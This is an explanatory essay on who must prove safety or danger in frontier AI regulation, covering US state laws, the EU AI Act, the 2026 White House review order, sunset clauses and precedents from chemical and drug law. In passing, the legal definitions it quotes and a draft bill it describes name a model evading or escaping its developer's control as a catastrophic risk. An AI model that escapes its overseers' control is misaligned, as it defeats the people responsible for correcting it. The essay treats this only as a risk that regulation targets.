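# Burden of Proof and Sunset Clauses in Regulating Frontier AI

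## Frontier AI rules, burdens of proof and laws that expire

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written rules for the companies that build these models. Two questions about such rules have little to do with computing. One is who bears the burden of proof, those who want the state to intervene or those who want it to stay out, and how much evidence they need. The other is whether a rule stays in force until a legislature repeals it or has a sunset clause, which ends it on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

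### What counts as frontier AI

An early definition comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies. It applies the term "frontier AI" to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks; the large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The researchers chose "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

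They had three reasons for treating these models separately from other software. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and tests can miss them. Once a model is released for broad use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the developer's safeguards. In 2023 these concerns were mostly about the next generation of models. By April 2026 there was a concrete case in Mythos, an Anthropic model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the model's restricted release.

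Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition, which depends on whether a model could be dangerous, was too imprecise for regulatory use. They suggested starting with the amount of computation used in training, and American legislators did so. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's frontier law in an archive of AI legislation, counts a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, including those in later rounds of training on the same model. A machine performing 10^18 operations every second would need a little over three years to reach it.

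SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

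The compute threshold is only a proxy for danger, and Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for it. The Biden administration first used the figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers are also learning to get similar capabilities from less training compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can work out before training whether the law will apply to it. SB 53 lists early determination among the qualities that a good definition should have, along with simplicity and the ability of outsiders to verify it. A compute threshold is also simple, but it is probably harder for outsiders to verify, since the developer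 keeps the records.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, with a different consequence. Maldonado explains that a model above this threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to prove one's case, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a homeowner sues an electrician over a house fire. One expert blames the wiring, another blames a heater that the homeowner left running, and the judge cannot tell who is right but still has to rule. The homeowner brought the claim and carries the burden, so the electrician wins, even though nobody has shown that the wiring was sound.

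In policy there is usually no judge, and the burden of proof works as a default that determines whether the state acts or refrains when the evidence about a technology is inconclusive. Under California's SB 53, the state mostly refrains. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or at release, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model. To penalize a large developer for breaking the act, the state's attorney general must bring a civil action, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

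Pre-release clearance has the opposite default, so a developer may not release a model until an authority has accepted the case for its safety. The developer would typically submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The White House briefly considered something close to this in spring 2026, after the Mythos release, when the economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access.

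The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how strong the evidence must be. Both apply in SB 53's whistleblower provision. An engineer who assesses catastrophic risk at a frontier developer might report a danger to the attorney general and be dismissed a month later. If she sues, she must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that unlawful retaliation contributed to her dismissal. The burden then passes to the company, which must show by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the judge finds the company's explanation only probably true, the judge must decide for the engineer.

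Suppose the standard of proof is 75%, although legislatures don't reason this precisely. If the state carries the burden, it may restrict a model only when the probability that the model is unacceptably dangerous is at least 75%. If the developer carries it, the developer must show with at least 75% probability that the model is acceptably safe, so the state may restrict the model whenever the probability of danger is above 25%. Between 25% and 75%, the outcome depends entirely on who has the burden. A higher standard widens this range and so makes the assignment of the burden more important. At a standard of 95%, the range runs from 5% to 95%, while at a standard just above 50% it almost disappears.

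There is also an information asymmetry, meaning that the developer has relevant facts that the regulator lacks. The developer has the training records, the internal test results and the staff who understand them, so a regulator with the burden of proof may have to build its case from material that the developer controls.

### Five kinds of time limit

A civil judgment usually settles a dispute for good, but new evidence about AI keeps emerging, which is one reason legislators attach dates to their rules. These dates have quite different effects, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by what happens if nobody has acted when the date comes.

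A sunset clause makes a rule, power or programme expire unless the legislature passes a law to keep it. One proposed use concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can displace every state rule on a subject, or it can set a federal floor that displaces only weaker rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft in which preemption would last only three years.

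A review clause requires somebody to reassess a rule by a set date, but the rule stays the same unless somebody then changes it. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology, and send its recommendations to the legislature. If the legislature doesn't act on them, the threshold remains 10^26. The European version has more force because the AI Act lets the European Commission change the EU thresholds itself.

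A moratorium is a period in which governments, in this debate usually US states, may not make or enforce certain rules. When it expires, they regain that power without a vote. The best-known attempt would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The categories can overlap. A three-year preemption clause is a federal provision with a sunset, and it works as a moratorium for the states it binds. People also use the word for pauses imposed on companies. California's SB 867 bars firms for four years from making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

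Legislatures can also limit a rule by delaying its start. New York's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, was originally to take effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) changed the date to 1 January 2027. The disclosure and whistleblower duties in Illinois's frontier law begin the same day, but its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These delays give companies time to prepare but do not set an end date for the duties.

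Finally, an order can expire while the law behind it stays in force. The dismissed engineer in the example above could ask a Californian court for temporary protection while her case is pending. The statute lets the court grant this temporary order on weaker evidence than she needs to win the case. She would have to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation had occurred. The order would last until an authority or court had ruled, or until a time the court set, and she would have to make a further showing to get a longer injunction.

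### Where the law stands in December 2026

Three US states have frontier AI laws, and all three use the 10^26 threshold. California's has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and large developers must register with the state by the day it takes effect (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first of these laws to require a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as going well beyond the other two. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Congress has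 passed no comprehensive AI statute, and states were still legislating in its absence as of 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Some of these rules may change soon. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) counts the order among several federal attempts to preempt state law without a statute. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain, because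 Democrats take over both chambers in January while a Republican remains president. Meanwhile, Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published recommendations for further legislation on 18 November, including safety standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

### How a sunset clause renews the burden

Before a rule exists, its supporters carry the burden. They need a majority in each chamber and, normally, a governor's or president's signature, and if the legislature deadlocks, the rule fails. Once the rule is law, the burden shifts to its opponents, who need a majority to repeal it, and deadlock leaves it in place. SB 53's duties on developers have no end date, so a company that considers them useless, or a critic who considers the threshold obsolete, has to win a new vote to change the law.

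A sunset clause moves the burden of proof back to the rule's supporters. On the expiry date, deadlock once more means no rule, so supporters have to make their case again with whatever evidence has accumulated since the first vote. A review clause can produce the same evidence and debate, but it leaves the burden with the rule's opponents.

A sunset clause can make either regulation or deregulation harder to sustain, depending on which law it applies to. When a state safety law is due to expire, supporters of supervising developers have to win a second vote to keep it, and when a federal preemption clause is due to expire, opponents of state regulation have to do the same.

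To renew a rule under a plain sunset clause, though, its supporters need only a majority, because the clause sets no standard of proof. A legislature may therefore renew a rule without reviewing its record, or let a useful one expire because it had no time to consider it. Organised interests can also affect the result through regulatory capture, which steers regulation toward the interests of a regulated industry or firm and away from the public interest. A renewal date gives companies a set time to press for weaker rules, but it also gives everyone else a chance to remove rules that companies have already shaped in their favour.

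Legislators can also make a company's permission expire while keeping the rule itself permanent. In New York, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. This puts the burden of acting on the company, but the burden is light so far because the statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contact details and includes no evidence about safety.

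## Who should have to make the case, the state or the developer

Thierer (2014), an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that the creators of a new technology generally shouldn't need officials' approval before they develop and deploy it. He says the state should let people experiment by default and deal with problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. "The burden of proof rests on those who favor precautionary regulation," he writes.

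He contrasts this view with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that the state should restrict or forbid an innovation until its developers prove it will cause no harm. Hardly any product could pass that test, and defenders of precaution usually mean something weaker. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the white paper behind Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir similarly define the principle as anticipatory action before full certainty. They object that some policymakers now present any such caution as luddism.

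The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle lowers the standard of proof but can leave the burden with the state. Thierer's version moves the burden to the developer and requires near-certain proof. A legislator can therefore accept the Rio version and reject Thierer's.

### The case for putting the burden on the state

The oldest argument for Thierer's default is a presumption of liberty. John Stuart Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants a restriction or prohibition. People do too many harmless things to justify each one in advance, and if they had to, officials would decide which reasons were good enough.

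American courts apply an especially strong form of this presumption to speech, and rarely allow the state to require permission before publication. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for AI tools that generate speech, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines, looks like the kind of prior restraint that the US Constitution forbids. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of approval rules, also treats the First Amendment as a litigation risk, although it starts from the premise that restricting the release of dangerous models is in the public interest.

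Thierer's second argument is that a policy can do harm that nobody notices. He takes it from the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat, who complained that people judge a policy by its immediate effects and miss the later ones. Someone injured by a product the state permitted can be identified and may sue, but people who would have benefited from a product the state blocked usually never learn that they lost anything. Officials can therefore expect more blame for permitting a bad product than for blocking a good one, which probably makes them too cautious. Giving the state the burden of proof is a way to correct for this.

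Thierer's main example is the internet, whose commercial use the US government prohibited until 1989. A 1982 handbook at MIT warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, was illegal. Online shopping, search engines and social networks followed once the network opened to business in the early 1990s. He thinks the people behind the ban meant well but couldn't imagine what it was preventing. The example also shows how a rule can outlast the reason for it. A ban on private profit made sense for a small, government-funded research network, but it stayed in force while the network grew into something else. This could happen sooner with AI, since a rule written for this year's models may fit next year's badly.

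The internet is weaker evidence about frontier AI, though. In the 1990s, most of the damage a bad website could do was small and reversible, so trial and error was a low-risk way to learn. Thierer relies on this kind of learning when he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm" before the state restricts a technology. His test works when early failures are survivable and give warning of larger ones. If legislators applied it strictly to a catastrophe that has never happened, no evidence could meet it.

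Thierer seems to leave room for such cases. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position as allowing experiments unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with specific abuses. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a particular model's dangers are concrete and near-term enough to qualify.

### Two estimates of the benefits at stake

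Levine (2025), in the Cato Institute's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, describes the unseen costs of regulating AI. An opportunity cost is what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. Levine argues that a rule on AI is expensive to administer and reduces firms' output in the short run, and that in the long run it also keeps some products from ever appearing. He compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that many industries use, so he expects a rule on models to affect far more than the companies that train them. For example, a manufacturer that needed new approval every time it altered a model or gave it a new task would lose some of the savings it wanted from AI.

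Levine cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10% within a few years, but he gives no dollar figure of his own. He also calls European regulation a key reason the European Union trails the United States in technology. The seven largest US technology firms have 20 times the market value of the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 venture capitalists invested 165% more in American startups than in European ones.

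These figures don't isolate the effect of regulation. Europe also has more fragmented capital markets and many more languages, and American firms were far ahead before the EU adopted its data protection regulation in 2016 or the AI Act in 2024. Levine's paper also covers much more than frontier AI. It discusses hundreds of state bills, including ones on deepfakes and liability, so it gives little idea of what a law aimed at a few large developers would cost.

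The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which according to CFO Dive lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. It attributes $39 billion to lower procurement costs, because federal contractors would become more productive, and $561 billion to higher tax receipts, because faster adoption of AI would raise GDP. S&P Global (2025) reports the same total for a ten-year pause on state rules.

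About 94% of the saving therefore depends on how much extra growth preemption would cause. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of US output, so $561 billion in receipts would require about $3.3 trillion in additional output over the decade, or a little under 1% of the total. That isn't absurd if AI proves as productive as its developers hope. But the estimate assumes that state laws would otherwise hold back adoption by this much, which is a large part of what is in dispute. The assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

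Another calculation by CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, gives $65 billion in procurement savings and up to $204 billion in tax receipts over a decade. The total of up to $269 billion is less than half of the larger estimate, so the result is evidently sensitive to its inputs. Both totals count only procurement and taxes, leaving out any harm that the state laws might prevent. They also cover all state AI laws, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025 by CCIA's count, and only a handful of these are frontier safety laws.

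Supporters of state regulation consider its costs small. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, a reply to Thierer and his co-author Kevin Frazier, calls them trivial for trillion-dollar companies and complains that the two never estimate them. The claim that costs are small is plausible for the largest developers but less so for smaller ones. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that Anthropic or OpenAI could absorb the cost of pre-release compliance much more easily than a startup could. A revenue threshold like California's $500 million would spare startups, but it would also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model.

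### The case for putting the burden on developers

Mill defended liberty most strongly in matters that concern only the person acting, such as a mountaineer's decision to risk a climb, and he accepted that society may step in to prevent harm to others. If a criminal uses a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who never agreed to the risk and may never have used the model. The developer earns the revenue from a release while strangers bear part of the risk, so a developer that considers only its own gains and losses will tend to release too early. Lawsuits can correct this only in part, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and damages cannot compensate people who have died.

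Some of these harms are also irreversible. If a regulator delays a safe model for 90 days, the public loses 90 days of its benefits, but the developer can still release it afterwards. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. While evidence is still coming in, it makes sense to risk delaying a safe model rather than releasing a dangerous one.

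Opponents answer that delay can do permanent harm too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* mentions the lives that faster diagnosis might save and the hospitals that could use a new model to improve their cybersecurity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected more generally to strong forms of the precautionary principle, arguing that regulation carries its own risks, so a principle that forbids every risky act also forbids the regulation. The argument from irreversibility therefore doesn't justify delay every time someone can imagine a disaster. It is strongest when the possible harm is much larger than the benefits lost while waiting.

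A technology that improves quickly also leaves less time for trial and error. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock give examples of experts who misjudged exponential growth. In early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 as less prevalent than the flu. For over a decade the International Energy Agency predicted that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. A government that waits for proof of harm from a technology growing exponentially may get that proof too late. However, the solar example also supports Thierer's side, because the agency underestimated something mostly beneficial.

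Developers control most of the evidence. Courts sometimes assign the burden of proof to the party with better access to the facts, and that reasoning supports placing it on developers. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. Outside auditors often need data and computing power that the companies manage.

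Who bears the burden of proof affects what developers choose to find out. Suppose a company suspects that its new model could help someone attack a power grid. If the state has to prove the danger, the company is better off not testing for it, because a bad result would be evidence against the company. If the company has to prove safety, a missing test counts against it, so it has a reason to run one. A duty to disclose test results would reduce the state's disadvantage without shifting the burden, but unless the law also required testing, it would cover only the tests a company had run.

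### Can a developer show that a model is safe?

*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. Some of this evidence is technical and covers the model's outputs, internal workings and training. The rest is about the company, including how well it protects the model from theft and whether it could handle an emergency.

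The evidence still has to be assembled into an argument, which is the purpose of a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues, sorts these arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but won't. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

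Suppose a developer has to show that its chatbot won't give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. It might first argue that the model is unable to, because specialists who tried to extract as much help as they could found that it added little to what a search engine provides. If the next version gives much more help, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to rely on controls, such as filters that block dangerous answers and staff who monitor suspicious accounts. If it then publishes the weights, it loses those controls too, because users can run the model on their own machines and remove the filters. The same model could therefore have a good safety case while it runs only on the company's servers, but none once anyone can download it.

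Critics object that nobody can prove a model is safe, so requiring developers to do so amounts to a ban. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks what "safety" means, who defines it and how long the proof takes. AEI points out that language models still hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, and argues that if developers with full access to their own models can neither predict nor eliminate these failures, it is unclear how a government could certify a model as safe.

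This is a good objection to the principle as Thierer defines it, because nobody could show that a model will never cause any harm, let alone that AI in general won't. The usual reply is that a regulator would ask about a specific system and specific dangers. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, only has to show that one design meets a list of requirements, which it can do even though aircraft sometimes crash. Likewise, a developer could show that its chatbot gives amateurs little help with weapons even if the chatbot sometimes invents court cases.

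The reply depends on how good the available tests are. Aircraft requirements draw on decades of accident investigations, and frontier models have no comparable record. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that testing is furthest along in cybersecurity, because a model either exploits a software vulnerability or it doesn't. Whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon is far more contested.

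Even in cybersecurity, though, danger is easier to prove than safety. A model that breaks into a test system clearly has the ability to do so, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or gave up too early. Such a benchmark is therefore more useful to a state that has to prove danger than to a developer that has to prove safety.

If developers had the burden of proof, some models would in practice be banned until testing methods improve. Supporters of affirmative safety accept this because they don't think a company should release a highly capable model when nobody can say what it might do. Opponents would reply that testing methods improve partly through experience with released models. Staged release, in which a developer starts with a few users and expands access as results come in, provides some of that experience at lower risk.

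### How three areas of law assign the burden

The best-known American decision on this question is the Supreme Court's Benzene case of 1980. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The federal workplace safety agency had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had good evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at much higher exposures, but little evidence that it did so at 10 parts per million. It assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest limit it considered feasible.

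The Court struck down the new limit. A plurality of the justices held that the agency first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk of serious harm to health. The agency could interpret the data cautiously, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions, but it could not presume the risk. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that workers would bear the consequences of scientific uncertainty. In 1987, after a fuller risk assessment, the agency issued the same limit of 1 part per million. Supporters of placing the burden on the state see the case as evidence that an agency can meet it, while critics see a seven-year delay in protecting workers.

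The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a similar burden for chemicals already on the market. To restrict one, the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome way of reducing it. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of an asbestos ban that the EPA had spent ten years preparing, largely because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA generally needed evidence of risk or wide exposure even to order a company to test a chemical, and it might not have that evidence without the test.

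Until 2016, the manufacturer of a new chemical had to notify the EPA and could start production after 90 days if the agency took no action. Congress then dropped the least-burdensome requirement, made it easier to order tests and required the EPA to decide on every new chemical before it goes on the market.

Under the EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a firm that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. The data requirements grow with the tonnage, and a firm that doesn't supply the data may not sell the substance. For substances of very high concern, a company may need authorisation, and must then show either that it adequately controls the risks or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. But when authorities want to restrict other substances, they still have to make the case. So the EU shifted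 the duty to produce evidence onto companies much more fully than the burden of proving safety. Requiring evidence doesn't guarantee its quality, and the European Chemicals Agency has found gaps in many of the files it has checked.

Drug approval places the heaviest burden on the company. Congress first required American manufacturers to submit safety evidence in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. A drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. She could delay the drug without proving it was harmful, and it was still off the American market when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress ended automatic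 approval, requiring the FDA to decide on each drug and manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

The drug system also causes the unseen losses that Thierer describes. Economists and physicians have argued since the 1970s that the 1962 law kept useful medicines, including some for heart disease, from American patients for years after Europeans had them.

### Which of these models suits frontier AI

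The Benzene approach works best for documented dangers. A government could use it for a model on the market that criminals have repeatedly exploited, or for one that has broken into systems in tests. It works poorly for an unprecedented catastrophe, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress would put the burden of proof on the state. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could try to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. If the judge were not convinced,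 the release would go ahead. To reduce the state's disadvantage, the bill would require outside evaluators to report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Under his proposal, the state could also block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. How far this would shift the burden of proof depends on whether the developer must show that safeguards have kept up or the state must show that they haven't.

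The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, resembles the old US rule for new chemicals. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But if the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through, which is a concern if several companies submit models in the same month.

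REACH's central idea, that a company must supply data before it can sell a product, fits frontier AI quite well. Developers have the evidence, and lawmakers could scale the requirements to training compute as the EU scales them to tonnage. Testing is again the weak point, because toxicologists have standard tests for whether a substance irritates the skin or harms fish, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the most important dangers.

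Drug approval has attracted the most attention as a precedent. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They consider it a bad fit for frontier AI if applied simplistically. A drug is a fixed compound with a known formula, whereas a model's behaviour, as Just Security notes, depends on further training, how people use it and the other systems it connects to. An approval could therefore be out of date soon after a company lets its first customer modify the model. A clinical trial with a few thousand volunteers can reveal a drug's common side effects, but a rare catastrophe might not show up in any trial of reasonable size.

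The case for requiring clearance is perhaps stronger for frontier AI than for most drugs, because a medicine mainly endangers patients who chose to take it, while a frontier model can endanger people who have never heard of it. But frontier AI lacks the reliable trials that make drug approval work, so clearance for a few well-defined dangers, beginning with cyberattacks, would suit it better than a general certificate of safety.

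### The 2026 debate over clearance and the order that followed

The White House's interest in clearance became public in early May 2026, a month after the restricted release of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) cited a New York Times report that officials were discussing a working group with technology executives to design a review process. Some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models but not the power to block their release.

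Two days after the Times report, Hassett went further and spoke of releasing models once they had been "proven safe". *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes him adding "just like an FDA drug".

His colleagues soon backed away from this. A senior official said that others had taken Hassett's words somewhat out of context and that the administration wanted a partnership with companies, according to Politico reporting relayed in Frognews' *Белият дом даде крачка назад за федералните проверки на новите AI*. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes resistance from the technology industry and other parts of the White House. The executive branch also lacks clear authority to make vetting mandatory, for reasons the former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed in an interview with Lawfare.

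President Trump was due to sign an AI safety order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, links the decision to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. The final order, which Trump signed in private on 2 June, allows up to 30.

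Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and use it to set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models". Agencies also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access to it. The 30 days end at the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, so the public release may come later.

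Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Section 3 also gives the government no power to stop a release, whatever it finds during the review. A company that disagrees with the government's assessment can release its model anyway, unless the government has authority under another law to stop it.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) defends voluntary testing as collaboration, in contrast to the EU's reliance on compliance duties and penalties. Companies may well show more to a partner than to an authority that can punish them. Just Security replies that a voluntary system cannot bind unwilling developers, including reckless companies and those that later change their minds. Just Security would keep the order's cyber benchmark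 but make the review mandatory.

Events that summer gave critics of regulation reason to doubt that the system was voluntary. When Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He writes that the government gave its evidence verbally and that no public standard defined what would make a model safe enough.

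Anthropic in effect had to satisfy the government before it could restore access, so the burden of proof had moved to the developer without any law specifying what it had to prove. Londoño, who opposes FDA-style approval and writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes this is in some ways worse than formal licensing, which at least involves published reasons and a chance to appeal. He wants Congress to set the terms by statute.

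The administration's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, repeated in July that it rejected formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). Officials had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan would leave out cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. Those models may be less capable, but a developer can't recall them after a mistake.

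Senate negotiators were by then working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, while overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under any such power, someone independent would have to judge the evidence, whichever side had to supply it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

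## How much evidence should be required before the state acts

A legislature that regulates frontier AI before a catastrophe has happened acts on a probability. The probability it should require before acting depends on how much damage the catastrophe would do, how much of that damage a rule would prevent, and what the rule would cost.

### The simplest rule for action

Suppose a harm that would cost society H dollars has a probability p of happening. With no rule, the expected loss is p × H, the average loss over many situations like this one. A rule that prevents a share e of the harm, by making it less likely or less severe, reduces the expected loss by p × e × H. It also costs C, which covers compliance, enforcement and the benefits people lose when useful products arrive late or never. The state should act when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

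p × e × H > C

Dividing both sides by e × H gives the lowest probability at which the rule is worth having, C / (e × H). The American judge Learned Hand made a similar comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent. He weighed the cost of a precaution against the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do.

Suppose a rule costs $2 billion and would prevent half of a $100 billion harm. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of the harm is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If the probability is 10%, the rule prevents $5 billion of harm on average, for an expected net benefit of $3 billion. A state that applied a "more likely than not" standard would reject this rule, because 10% is below 50%.

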